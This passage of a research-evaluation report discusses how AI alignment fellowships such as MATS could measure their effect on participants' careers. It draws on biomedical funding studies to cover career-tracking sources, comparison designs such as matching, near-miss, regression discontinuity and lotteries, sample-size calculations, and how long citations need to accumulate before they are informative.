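| Grant register | NIH's public database | Everyone the funder pays | Rejected applicants, and people with other funders |
| Publication index | Scopus | Authors in indexed journals | People whose work stays inside a company |
| Payroll-linked records | UMETRICS | Staff paid from grants at participating universities | Anyone never paid from such a grant |
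| Public profiles | LinkedIn, staff pages | People who are visible online | People who keep no profile or have left the field |
| Survey | MSRI | Anyone who replies | People who have moved, lost interest or done badly |

Grant registers are the most complete source for the outcome they record, but they don't distinguish failure from other kinds of success. About 10% of the NCI's K99 holders never applied for a research grant. Some had failed to find a faculty job, while others had moved abroad or joined a company.

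An index of publications covers more employers, but researchers using one have to work out which papers belong to which person. At Mayo, Ehlers and colleagues searched Scopus by name and hospital, then used middle initials, departments and topics to separate people with similar names. Permanent author identifiers make it easier to track the people who have them. Someone who changes both surname and employer can still seem to have stopped publishing.

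UMETRICS, a collection of US universities' spending records, shows who was paid from each grant, and researchers can link it to people's later earnings. The Good Science Project, a science-policy group, describes a study of laboratories that depended on a single R01 grant and waited more than 30 days for its renewal. Their staff's earnings fell by 20% compared with those of staff in similar laboratories that had no gap, whereas a grant register would have shown only a short pause in funding. The earnings data also covered people after they left the university, so the researchers could rule out the explanation that they had found better-paid jobs in industry.

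Of these sources, only surveys let researchers ask people why they made a choice, though the answers tend to favour the programme. Just over half of the K99 holders invited to take an NCI survey replied, and 95% of those who did thought the award had helped them compete for an independent post.

### What carries over to alignment

Alignment programmes could copy the method now. They have complete lists of participants and start dates, and MATS's 446 alumni far outnumber the people in the Michigan or Mayo studies. If two groups of fellows each produced 100 dated job starts, the rough calculation used for Michigan would give the hazard ratio a margin of error of about 30% either way. The programmes would also need the same records for the applicants they rejected, as the NCI had for its own.

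Alignment research has no equivalent of the R01, which works as a milestone because one funder awards it, nearly every biomedical scientist wants it, and its meaning has changed little in decades. An alignment researcher might work at a charity, a university, a government institute or an AI company, and evaluators disagree about which of these jobs count. A programme could instead record the dates of several events, such as a first year of funded research, a first full-time post and a first post leading other researchers, and publish a curve for each.

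Winning an R01 is closest to the last of these, so the 4.6 to 7.4 years in the K99 study don't indicate how long a fellow will take to find a first alignment job. They are more relevant to how long fellows might take to lead their own research, but are probably too long even for that, because people can start an alignment organisation without a PhD or a faculty post.

Short follow-up is a harder limit, since even MATS's earliest alumni have less than five years of it, compared with 25 for the earliest NIH cohort. Waiting will only partly solve this. By 2036 MATS could plot a 14-year curve, but the last years of the curve would cover only people who joined when the field had a few hundred people. The NIH's cohorts differed noticeably from one five-year period to the next, and alignment hiring has changed much faster than biomedical funding.

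People in alignment also change jobs faster. Hechtman's three-year rule suits scientists on five-year grants, but someone in alignment could leave, return and leave again within three years without ever being counted as having left. A six-month gap might work better, provided the evaluator checks whether a gap of three or twelve months would change the result.

Work inside companies is the hardest to track because it may produce neither a grant nor a paper. Large funders could build a partial substitute for payroll records by asking the organisations they support when their research staff started and left. This would cover much of the non-profit side of the field, but evaluators would still have to rely on public profiles and direct contact to track people at AI companies.

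## How can a programme's effect be separated from its selection?

Even a complete, dated job history for every fellow wouldn't tell a funder how many of the jobs the fellowship caused. Programmes pick the applicants they think most likely to succeed, so fellows should do better than rejected applicants even if the fellowship does nothing for them. The gap between the two groups has two parts:

observed gap = effect on the fellows + gap that would have existed anyway

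Suppose 80% of fellows and 30% of rejected applicants work in the field after two years. If 60% of the fellows would have done so without the fellowship, its effect accounts for 20 percentage points of the 50-point gap and selection for the other 30. Nobody can observe the 60%, and the methods for isolating a programme's effect differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### Would someone else have got the job?

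The 60% figure covers only the counterfactual for the person. The counterfactual for the job also matters, because a new hire adds less to the field if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good.

Suppose a fellowship brings someone into the field who would never otherwise have entered it, and she takes a two-year research post. Without her, the employer would have taken three more months to hire the runner-up, who would have done 90% as much work per month. The fellow does 24 months of work, but the runner-up would have done the equivalent of 18.9 months (0.9 × 21), so the gain is about five months of work. The gain is smaller if the runner-up now leaves the field, and larger if the runner-up fills another alignment post that would have stayed empty.

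The evidence on how easily employers could replace a fellow is mixed. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a special-projects post, and a hiring manager elsewhere said that at least 20 candidates per round usually looked ready to advance. Yet some posts stay open for months. Both can be true if employers have plenty of junior applicants but few experienced managers and mentors. A junior placement would then be more likely than a senior one to displace another candidate, and a fellow who founds an organisation may displace nobody.

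Employers are the best people to ask about a programme's effect on hiring. At the time of each hire, an evaluator could ask the manager who else was in the final group and what would have happened if the successful candidate had not applied. 80,000 Hours has come closest to this, by reporting 15 headhunting placements in which the employer was not otherwise considering the candidate. A fellowship can also benefit employers by saving them time on screening, even when they would have hired the same person without it.

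### A year sooner

A programme can also help people who would have entered the field anyway, by getting them there earlier. This is **acceleration**. Suppose every fellow starts an alignment job one year after applying, and otherwise identical applicants who didn't get a place start after two years.

| | Fellows | Similar people without the fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| In the field 18 months after applying | 100% | 0% |
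| In the field after three years | 100% | 100% |
| Average time in the field by year three | 2 years | 1 year |

A single check at year three would show no effect, while one at 18 months would suggest that nobody would have entered without the fellowship. The difference in restricted mean time correctly shows that the fellowship added one year of work per fellow.

Follow-up should start on the day of the admission decision for both accepted and rejected applicants. A five-month fellowship keeps people out of the job market for five months, during which some rejected applicants will find jobs. Counting from the end of the fellowship would leave out this delay.

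Starting a year sooner adds a year of work only if the person still stops on the same date. That is roughly true of someone who will work on alignment until advanced AI arrives. But if people tend to burn out after five years, starting sooner just moves those five years earlier. This is another reason to record the end date of every job.

Helping someone enter alignment sooner is usually worth much less than bringing in someone who would never have entered. One new person who works in the field for ten years adds as much time as ten people who each start a year earlier.

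### Asking the participants

The cheapest method is to ask alumni how likely they would have been to enter the field without the programme. If 100 alumni have alignment jobs and their answers average 70%, the programme is estimated to have caused 30 of those careers. But nobody can check the 70%. Alumni may give the programme too much credit because they liked it, or too little because they think of themselves as self-made.

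In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The specialist who audited the 17 programmes in 2026 argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment anyway. That seems plausible, but people who thought MATS would help them a great deal would probably give the same answer. Their willingness to go without a stipend doesn't show what they would have done if MATS had rejected them.

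A programme could make such answers more useful by asking every applicant, before the decision, how likely they would be to enter the field if rejected. It could then check what the rejected applicants did. If only 50% of those who gave themselves a 70% chance of entering the field did so, the evaluator would know roughly how far to adjust the fellows' answers.

### Constructing a comparison group

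**Matching** compares each participant's outcomes with those of similar non-participants. The evaluator chooses which characteristics must be the same, such as degree and previous papers, from those recorded before the decision.

Exact matches become scarce when people are matched on many characteristics. The evaluator can instead estimate the probability *p* that a person with a given set of characteristics would take part. Each participant counts once, and each non-participant counts *p*/(1 − *p*) times. A non-participant who had a 75% chance of taking part counts as three people, and one who had a 20% chance counts as a quarter of a person. The weighted non-participants then resemble the participants on everything the evaluator has measured.

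Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, used this method to study long-term research funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US charity, typically funds biologists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is lenient at their first review. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, most of whom relied on shorter NIH grants for defined projects. They dropped four HHMI scientists whose records were too good to match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of an appointment. They weighted the rest and compared how much each group's output had changed.

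By this estimate, HHMI funding increased the number of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number in the most-cited 1%. The two groups' output didn't begin to diverge until four or five years after the appointment, so an evaluation at year three would have found no effect.

An evaluator who counted NIH R01 grants would have wrongly concluded that HHMI scientists, one of the most productive groups in biology, were in decline. They applied for only about 60% as many R01s as the prize winners, and reviewers gave their applications worse scores. The HHMI scientists needed the money less and may have put less effort into applying.

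The main weakness of matching is that the selectors may have known something the evaluator doesn't. HHMI's panel might have recognised scientists who were about to do their best work. Azoulay and colleagues reply that HHMI scientists also produced 35% more "flops", papers cited less than anything they had published before, which you wouldn't expect if the panel had just picked better people. But if the scientists' total output rose by 39%, the share of their papers that flopped barely changed, so this is weaker evidence of risk-taking than the 35% figure suggests, although the two estimates use somewhat different methods. HHMI scientists also had more money and published no more papers per dollar, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the longer horizon.

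An alignment study would have the same weakness. Mentors see work tests and interviews as well as application forms. If they choose well, a fellow will tend to be stronger than a rejected applicant with an identical form, so matching on the form will overstate the fellowship's effect.

### People who nearly got in

A **near-miss comparison** reduces this problem by comparing the lowest-ranked applicants who got in with the highest-ranked applicants who didn't. The evaluator checks that the two groups had similar records beforehand and follows everyone in both. If selectors can barely tell these applicants apart, which of them get in is close to random.

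*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studies a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhDs. The funder used a hard threshold, so every winner scored higher than every loser. The paper compares winners one or two places above the threshold with losers one or two places below it.

| | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
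| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, those just above the line had also won about €180,000 more in later grants than those just below it. Neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list showed no such gap, which suggests that the award, rather than a steady rise in ability, caused it.

Part of the gap arose because people just below the line applied less often. If people just above the line had applied 59% of the time but succeeded only as often per application as those below it (10/40), about 15% would have won a mid-career grant. The difference in application rates therefore accounts for about five of the 16 percentage points, or about eight if the calculation is done in the other order. The rest comes from a higher success rate per application among those above the line.

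Bol and colleagues found that the award made people more successful, but they found no corresponding jump in publications or citations. They suggest that later reviewers treated the first award as a sign of quality, or that winners had more time to write good proposals.

Alignment employers could easily behave like those reviewers. If they hire a fellow because MATS chose her, a near-miss study will correctly show that the fellowship gets people jobs. But she may have taken the job from an equally good applicant just below the cutoff, in which case the field is no larger. A study of applicants therefore can't replace questions to employers.

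*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a later replication covering 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America, suggests that the Dutch result was unusually large. Among all applicants, 26% of early winners later won another grant, compared with 15% of losers. Among those close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. The replication attributes about three points of the 11-point gap to the first grant and the rest to differences that already existed. If that is right, comparing all winners with all losers would make the grant look almost four times as effective as it was.

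### When unsuccessful applicants drop out

Near-miss studies can still go wrong if the evaluator looks only at people who stayed in the field. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) studied junior scientists whose applications for an NIH R01 grant scored within five points of the funding line, 561 just above it and 623 just below. A near miss raised a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system within ten years by 12.6 percentage points.

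In the first five years, 16.1% of papers by the near-miss scientists who stayed were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the near winners. Wang and colleagues concluded that an early failure seems to make those who persevere better scientists.

The near misses may have done better only because the weaker ones among them had left. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed people from the near-winner group until equal shares of both groups remained. They removed those with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall, to raise the near winners' average as far as possible, but the near misses still did better.

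Selection can satisfy even this seemingly demanding test. Suppose each group starts with 50 strong scientists and 50 weak ones, and failure changes nobody's ability.

| | Near winners | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Strong scientists who stay | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Weak scientists who stay | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Share of stayers who are strong | 50% | 83% |
| Share after removing 20 weak near winners | 67% | 83% |

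The near misses still look better because ten strong near winners left for unrelated reasons, and removing weak near winners doesn't restore the strong ones to the comparison. The same objection appears in the replication, which found the higher citation rates among near misses who applied again, but no difference when it included everyone near the funding cutoff. Selection is therefore the better explanation, although Wang and colleagues also used a regression method that gave the same result as their main comparison.

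A study of alignment should likewise keep people who leave the field in its sample. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows stay and write an average of two papers each, while 60 of 100 near misses stay and average 2.4. Among those who stayed, the near misses look 20% more productive. But if the study includes leavers and counts them as having written no alignment papers, the fellows produced 160 papers and the near misses 144.

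### Discontinuities and lotteries

There are often too few people right at the line. **Regression discontinuity** also uses applicants further away, and allows for the fact that people with higher scores tend to do better anyway. In its simplest form the evaluator fits

*Y* = *a* + *bD* + *c* × score + error

where *Y* is the outcome and *D* is 1 for people above the cutoff and 0 for people below it. The term *c* × score captures the gradual improvement with score, and *b* is the sudden jump at the cutoff. If nothing else changes there, the programme caused the jump.

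The evaluator has to check that applicants couldn't push their own scores above the cutoff, for example by looking for an unusual number of scores just above it. The evaluator also has to check the shape of the relationship between scores and outcomes, because fitting a straight line to a curved relationship can create a false jump at the cutoff.

In a **fuzzy** discontinuity, crossing the cutoff makes a place more likely but not certain. The evaluator divides the jump in outcomes by the jump in the chance of a place. If people just above the cutoff are 20 percentage points more likely than those just below it to get a place, and four points more likely to enter the field, the effect of a place is 4/20, or 20 percentage points.

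Either version estimates the effect on people at the cutoff. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008) points out that this answers whether a programme should expand slightly. It doesn't establish the average effect on everyone the programme accepts.

A **lottery** avoids most of these assumptions. The programme admits its favourites, rejects applicants who fall well short, and draws lots among the rest. The evaluator then compares everyone who won the draw with everyone who lost it, including winners who turned down the place and losers who later joined another programme. Because chance alone decides who is in each group, differences in ability tend to even out as more applicants enter the draw.

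### Where MATS draws the line

The applicant numbers for MATS 10.0, the summer 2026 cohort, show how hard it can be to find a usable cutoff (MATS, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*).

| Stage | Applicants |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 |
| Mentors invited to a test or interview, or otherwise took further | 519 |
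| At least one mentor's stream ranked them | 189 |
| Received an offer | 126 |

A "stream" is a mentor or group of mentors with their own research projects. The remaining 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list.

The only sharp score cutoff comes before the mentors' review. For the largest track, empirical research, a language model graded each application, and MATS combined the grades into one score, weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical ability and 15% for soft skills. About 600 people advanced based on their scores.

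That leaves about 200 who went through in other ways. According to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, they included 14 people with top results on a coding test and 133 whom the language model had recommended for particular streams. Mentors ranked five of the first group and 22 of the second. The cutoff therefore doesn't fully determine even who reaches the mentors.

Reaching the mentors also doesn't make a place likely. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides applicants to the empirical track into five equal groups by score. In the second-highest group, 58% reached the mentors and 8.4% got onto a stream's ranking, or about one in seven of those who reached the mentors. Roughly three quarters of ranked applicants in this track got offers, so getting past the cutoff raised the chance of an offer for people in this group by only about ten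 percentage points. The increase was probably smaller at the cutoff, since MATS reports that mentors ranked almost nobody from the bottom tenths of those they reviewed.

MATS also reports that mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers among those it says advanced in the regular way. This provides little evidence about the cutoff, because those 14 had almost certainly advanced through a different track. They averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the people the cutoff excluded averaged 1.78.

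A ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of admission at the cutoff is far too small to be useful. If a MATS place raised someone's chance of an alignment career by 20 points, people just above the cutoff would be only two points more likely to have such a career than people just below it.

The cutoff between an offer and the waiting list is more promising, because it determines who gets a place. But each stream has its own cutoff, and a mentor who sees three excellent applicants may take three instead of two. The cutoff then depends on who applied, and the person just below it may be noticeably weaker than the person just above. An evaluator would have to compare people within streams, as Bol and colleagues did within grant competitions, and check whether the last person accepted and the first person waitlisted had similar records.

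### How many applicants would it take?

Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the true shares in the field are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a difference between 50% and 40% takes 385 people per group. Larger differences take far fewer people, with 95 per group for 60% versus 40% and 55 for 50% versus 25%.

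Those numbers are for a lottery. A discontinuity design needs more people because everyone above the cutoff also has a higher score, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a place from the effect of being a better applicant. According to the World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, the required sample is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between having a place and the score. The factor grows if the evaluator discards scores far from the cutoff, as good practice usually requires. In four education studies re-examined in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, it was between 9 and 17.

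| Design | Factor | People per group to tell 50% from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 1 | 385 |
| Discontinuity, bell-shaped scores | 2.75 | about 1,060 |
| Discontinuity, evenly spread scores | 4 | 1,540 |
| Discontinuity, distant scores discarded | 9 to 17 | about 3,500 to 6,500 |

A fuzzy cutoff increases the required sample size further. At the MATS score cutoff, the chance of an offer rises by at most about ten percentage points, so a ten-point effect of a place would appear as only a one-point difference in outcomes. Detecting that difference would take about 39,000 people per group even in a lottery, and over 100,000 with the smallest sample-size multiplier for a discontinuity design. MATS gets about 2,200 applications in a round.

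It is feasible to compare people who were offered a place with those on the waiting list. With 126 people in one group and 63 in the other, a single round could reliably detect a difference of about 22 percentage points. Five rounds of the same size could together detect a difference of ten points. Including only the people closest to each stream's selection cutoff would make the groups more alike but also smaller.

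Programmes could also pool their data. If a fifth of the roughly 2,000 fellows expected in 2026 were close to their programme's admissions cutoff, the pooled sample would include about 400 people on the accepted side alone. The result would describe fellowships in general, so a good programme's results could hide a bad one's.

A small study that finds no significant effect doesn't show that a programme fails. If one MATS round showed a ten-point advantage for people with offers, the 95% interval would run from about −5 to +25. This would be weak evidence in the programme's favour, compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

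### The argument over a comparison study

The 2026 audit found that no programme had published a comparison group, and proposed one that would use existing records. Programmes would use past applicants' scores to identify those just above and just below the admission cutoff, then compare how many in each group were working full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. The discussion that followed raised several objections.

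Someone who selects participants for ML4Good objected that a near-miss study looks at the wrong people. In his experience, the three best participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and people who only just got in are almost never among the best. The auditor replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

Both claims could be right, and the problem would remain. Suppose a top fellow's career is worth 100 units and a marginal fellow's is worth 5. Raising the top fellow's chance of entering the field from 90% to 95% adds 5 units, while raising the marginal fellow's from 30% to 60% adds only 1.5. A near-miss study would measure only the second effect, because no programme rejects its best applicants. Such a study can therefore help a funder decide whether a programme should grow from 60 places to 70, but not whether it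 should exist. For the top fellows, evaluators have to rely on weaker evidence, such as what happened to people who turned down an offer.

Another commenter suggested that MATS randomise places for one cohort. A MATS representative replied that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that MATS can't make them work with anyone else. He also thought that advanced AI might be only a few years away, so matching one of the few mentors with a weaker fellow could be a serious mistake.

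This is a strong argument against a lottery among all good applicants, but a weaker one against a lottery for a stream's last place when the mentor can't decide between two people. If application data predict later performance poorly, as the evidence suggests, the mentor loses very little by choosing at random. The argument doesn't apply to the audit's proposal to study past applicants, since that wouldn't change who gets a place.

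With a retrospective study, a programme could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result was good. The audit suggested publishing the outcome definitions and method before anyone sees the data, and having someone classify applicants' careers without knowing who was accepted. Programmes could easily do both.

Many rejected applicants apply again or join another fellowship. Suppose a place at any fellowship raises the chance of an alignment career by 20 percentage points, and 30% of the people MATS rejects get a place elsewhere. Comparing accepted and rejected applicants will then show a difference of only 14 points (20 × 0.7). That is the right figure for a funder asking what MATS adds while the other fellowships exist, but it understates what the fellowships achieve together, so the evaluator should record which rejected applicants found another place.

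Finally, applicants provided their data for admissions decisions, and studying their careers is a different purpose. The audit's author said a programme would need either fresh consent or a documented assessment of its legitimate interest in the research, and should remove names before the analysis. A consent tick-box on the application form would solve this for future rounds, but it would not cover people who applied in 2023 or 2024, the applicants whose careers have had long enough to develop.

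## How long must citations accumulate before they are informative?

A recent paper's citation count is incomplete because the paper has had little time to be cited. Anyone comparing papers therefore has to choose a **citation window**, which is how long after publication to count citations.

An **open window** counts citations from publication to the present, which favours older papers. Suppose a paper from January 2022 gets 12 citations a year and one from January 2025 gets 20. At the end of 2026, the older paper leads by 60 to 40. A **fixed window** counts citations over the same length of time after publication for each paper. Over their first two years, the newer paper leads by 40 to 24. However, a fixed window leaves out later citations and can't be used for papers younger than the window. The usual advice is a minimum window of three to five years, according to *Dynamic disruption index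 across citation and cited references windows* (2025).

### How quickly rankings settle

The longest test of that advice uses journal papers published in 1980. Jian Wang compared their citations in each early window with their total after 31 years, and found low correlations for short windows. *Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values?* (Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Wang, 2013), a follow-up covering 475,391 of the papers, concludes that the correlation with the final ranking takes at least five years to reach 0.8, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The wait depends on the field. In his original study, Wang estimated it at three years for biomedical research and seven for mathematics and the humanities.

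*How to improve the prediction based on citation impact percentiles* (2013), by the same three researchers, gives figures for the earliest windows. A paper's rank at the end of its publication year explained 9% of the variation in its rank 31 years later (a correlation of 0.30), and its rank at the end of the following year explained 35% (a correlation of 0.59). Adding the journal's average citation rate, the number of authors, the length of the paper and the length of its reference list raised the 9% to 25% and the 35% to 43%. After about three years, the extra information no longer helped.

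Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2011), in *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy*, are more optimistic. They took 37,430 papers published in 2001 by researchers at Italian institutions and compared each year's ranking with the ranking at the end of 2008.

| Field | End of 2001 | End of 2002 | End of 2003 | End of 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
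| Biochemistry | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Electrical engineering | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Applied mathematics | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The mathematics figures seem reliable, because *Towards a new crown indicator* (2010) reports almost the same correlations, 0.25 and 0.59, for mathematics papers from 1999 at the same two ages.

Abramo and colleagues also sorted papers into five classes, from uncited to the most-cited quarter of cited papers. At the end of 2002, 16% of mathematics papers were at least two classes away from their 2008 class. By the end of 2003, the share had fallen to 10%, compared with 4% to 8% in other disciplines. They conclude that two years is enough for biology, chemistry, medicine and physics, and that three years is enough for engineering and earth science but not for mathematics.

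Most of the disagreement with the five-year figure arises because studies count the final total after different lengths of time. Abramo and colleagues counted citations over eight years, and the early citations are part of that total, so some of the correlation is automatic. Over 31 years, the early citations are a much smaller part of the total. Stern (2014) also found early counts useful in economics and political science, where the first two years explained more than half of the variation in later totals, but he followed papers from 2006 only to about 2012. Citations from a short window therefore predict reasonably well which papers people will be citing in six or eight years, but predict poorly which papers they will be citing in thirty.

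A count of zero is the least informative. About 43% of the Italian mathematics papers that had no citations by the end of 2002 had at least one by 2008.

### Why the best papers are hardest to spot

The correlations are even weaker among highly cited papers. Bornmann and colleagues found that significantly fewer than half of the papers that ended up in the top 1% were recognisable as such after three to five years. Part of the reason is statistical, because any correlation tends to shrink when the sample includes only papers with similar totals. Citations also attract more citations, so a small early lead or a lucky mention in a popular review can grow into a large difference.

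An obscure paper still has little chance of becoming famous. Abramo and colleagues cite work by Wolfgang Glänzel and others on papers from 1980, which found that those with few or no citations after three to five years very rarely became highly cited within 21 years. Suppose 100 of 10,000 papers will eventually be in the top 1%, and 40 of them are already there after four years. The other 60 will come from the 9,900 papers outside the early top 1%. Each of those 9,900 has only about a 0.6% chance of reaching the top 1%, but a funder who ignores them all will miss 60 of the eventual top 100.

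**Field normalisation** divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field and age. Jian Wang found that normalising slightly lowered the correlation between short-window and long-run citation counts. Within a single field and year, it divides every count by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. Across fields, it removes a difference that was easy to predict, since a biochemistry paper tends to get more citations than a mathematics paper both early and late. Normalisation makes comparisons between fields fairer, but it can't show which of two young papers in the same field will keep being cited.

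Judging a programme by its papers' average could be easier than judging one paper. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports that studies of larger units found short citation windows acceptable. Bornmann and colleagues seem to contradict this. They treated random sets of 50 to 1,000 papers as imaginary institutions and found that larger sets gave no better forecasts.

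That result follows from assigning papers at random, which makes the correlation between two averages the same as the correlation between individual counts, however large the sets are. Real institutions can differ persistently in quality, and averaging over many papers makes those differences easier to see. So averaging helps a funder compare two programmes only if one is better and each has enough papers.

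### Projecting a paper's citations

A more ambitious approach uses the shape of a paper's early citation history to forecast its later citations. Dashun Wang (a different researcher from Jian Wang), Song and Barabási (2013) proposed the best-known model of this kind in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*.

The model assumes that a paper's chance of getting another citation is the product of its existing citations, its remaining novelty and a "fitness" that represents how the research community responds to it. Novelty fades over time along a lognormal curve, which rises quickly and has a long tail. The total number of citations after time *t* is then

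*c*(*t*) = *m* × [exp(*λ* × Φ((ln *t* − *μ*)/*σ*)) − 1]

Here *m* is the average length of a reference list, which the paper sets at 30, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The other three parameters vary from paper to paper. **Relative fitness**, *λ*, determines how many citations a paper will ever get. **Immediacy**, *μ*, determines how soon they come, with the bulk arriving after roughly exp(*μ*). **Longevity**, *σ*, determines how slowly they tail off. As *t* grows, Φ approaches 1, so the lifetime total is *m*(exp(*λ*) − 1), whatever the values of *μ* and *σ*.

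For one physics paper that Wang, Song and Barabási used as an example, the first five years would contain about 22% of lifetime citations. The paper has *λ* = 2.87, *μ* = 7.38 and *σ* = 1.2, with time in days. At five years, or 1,825 days, (ln 1,825 − 7.38)/1.2 is 0.108 and Φ(0.108) is 0.543, so the projected total is 30 × [exp(2.87 × 0.543) − 1], or about 112 citations. The projected lifetime total is 30 × [exp(2.87) − 1], or about 499.

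The three parameters are difficult to estimate from a few years of data. The table compares this paper with an invented one that has *λ* = 4, *μ* = 7.92 and *σ* = 1.48.

| Total citations after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example paper | 11 | 33 | 58 | 85 | 112 | 231 | 422 | 499 |
| Invented paper | 12 | 33 | 57 | 84 | 113 | 270 | 782 | 1,608 |

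The two papers stay within one citation of each other for five years, but the invented paper eventually gets more than three times as many citations as the other. Ordinary year-to-year noise would hide the early difference.

Wang, Song and Barabási used each paper's citations from its first five years to predict a range for its 30-year citation count. The range contained the actual count for 93.5% of physics papers from the 1960s. How useful this is depends on how wide the ranges were. A range that includes both 422 and 782 citations would often be right without helping a funder choose between two projects.

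In *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), Wang, Mei and Hicks repeated the analysis and got much worse results. They report that nearly 15% of papers received absurd estimates, including values of *λ* above 10, which imply a lifetime total of more than 660,000 citations when *m* is 30. They also found that the model predicted long-term citations less well than the short-term count did.

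*Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), by the model's creators, attributed these errors to overfitting, in which a model follows the noise in a short record too closely. Standard regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values, avoids this. The response also maintained that the model beats the simple method even without regularisation, so the two sides still disagreed about how the methods compare.

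Regularisation is a sensible way to prevent absurd forecasts, but it makes exceptional papers harder to identify early. It pulls uncertain estimates towards typical values, so a paper that will have an unusual citation record gets an ordinary forecast until there is enough data to change it.

### Papers that people discover late

The model can't predict a change in the outside world. Wang, Song and Barabási give the example of Erdős and Rényi's mathematical work on random networks, whose citations rose sharply four decades later when network science emerged.

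Papers that go largely uncited for years ("sleep") and then suddenly attract many citations ("wake") are known as **Sleeping Beauties**, a term from a 2004 study by the bibliometrician Anthony van Raan. He measured how long a paper slept, how few citations it received each year while asleep, and how many it received in the four years after waking. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) summarizes his main findings. For papers with almost no citations during their sleep, the chance of waking falls rapidly as the sleep gets longer. The length of the sleep matters less for papers that had a few citations all along. Papers are also much less likely to wake to a large number of citations than to a modest one.

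Any definition that requires a minimum period of sleep has an arbitrary cutoff. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), by Qing Ke and colleagues, avoids this with a "beauty coefficient". It draws a straight line from the citations a paper got in its first year to those it got in its peak year, and adds up how far the paper fell below the line in between:

*B* = Σ (*ℓ*ₜ − *y*ₜ) / max(1, *y*ₜ), taken over every year *t* up to the peak

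where *y*ₜ is the number of citations in year *t* and *ℓ*ₜ is the height of the line. A paper whose citations rise steadily to the peak scores 0. One with no citations for ten years and then a peak of 20 scores 90, because the line rises by two a year and the gaps are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18. Ke and colleagues found that the most extreme cases often became important in a different discipline from the one in which they first appeared.

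Short windows also overrate papers whose citations peak early. *Is scientific literature subject to a sell-by-date?* (2009) sorts papers from 1981 into normal papers, early-peaking "flashes in the pan", and papers with delayed recognition. With a three-year window, the flashes in the pan had the highest normalised scores and the delayed papers had the lowest. As the window grew longer, scores fell for the flashes in the pan and rose for the delayed papers.

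### What this means for a funder of unusual research

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) found in *Bias against novelty in science* that late recognition is more common for novel work, which makes it matter more to funders than if it occurred at random. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant areas. They applied this test to just over a million articles from 2001, as they explain in their LSE piece of the same title.

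Their article for VoxEU reports that highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in citation windows shorter than three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel papers did worse in windows shorter than five years and had a clear advantage only after nine. The long-run advantage is modest. The three researchers wrote for Social Science Space that highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of reaching the top 1% of their field. If 1% of ordinary papers reach it, about 1.4% of highly novel ones do.

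Interdisciplinary work can also need a long citation window. Chen, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Interdisciplinarity and impact*, used articles from 2006 to find how long the window must be before the relationship between interdisciplinarity and citations becomes clear. Four years is enough if the measure is how many fields a paper draws on. It takes at least 11 years if the measure is how evenly the paper draws on them, and 13 if it is how different the fields are. They warn that these lengths may not hold for other datasets or other ways of classifying disciplines.

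A funder who renews grants every two years based on citations will therefore tend to cut unusual projects and keep conventional ones, even if the unusual ones are better on average. Raising the citation threshold for all projects would make this worse. A low count is not a sign of originality either, since most papers with few early citations are neither novel nor important. For unusual research, a two-year citation count is weak evidence either way, and the funder would do better to give it very little weight.

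### The citation counts at MATS

MATS's publication tracker counts citations over an open window, so earlier cohorts have had more time to accumulate them. Mean citations per fellow fall from 41.7 in cohort 5.0 to 2.2 in cohort 9.0.

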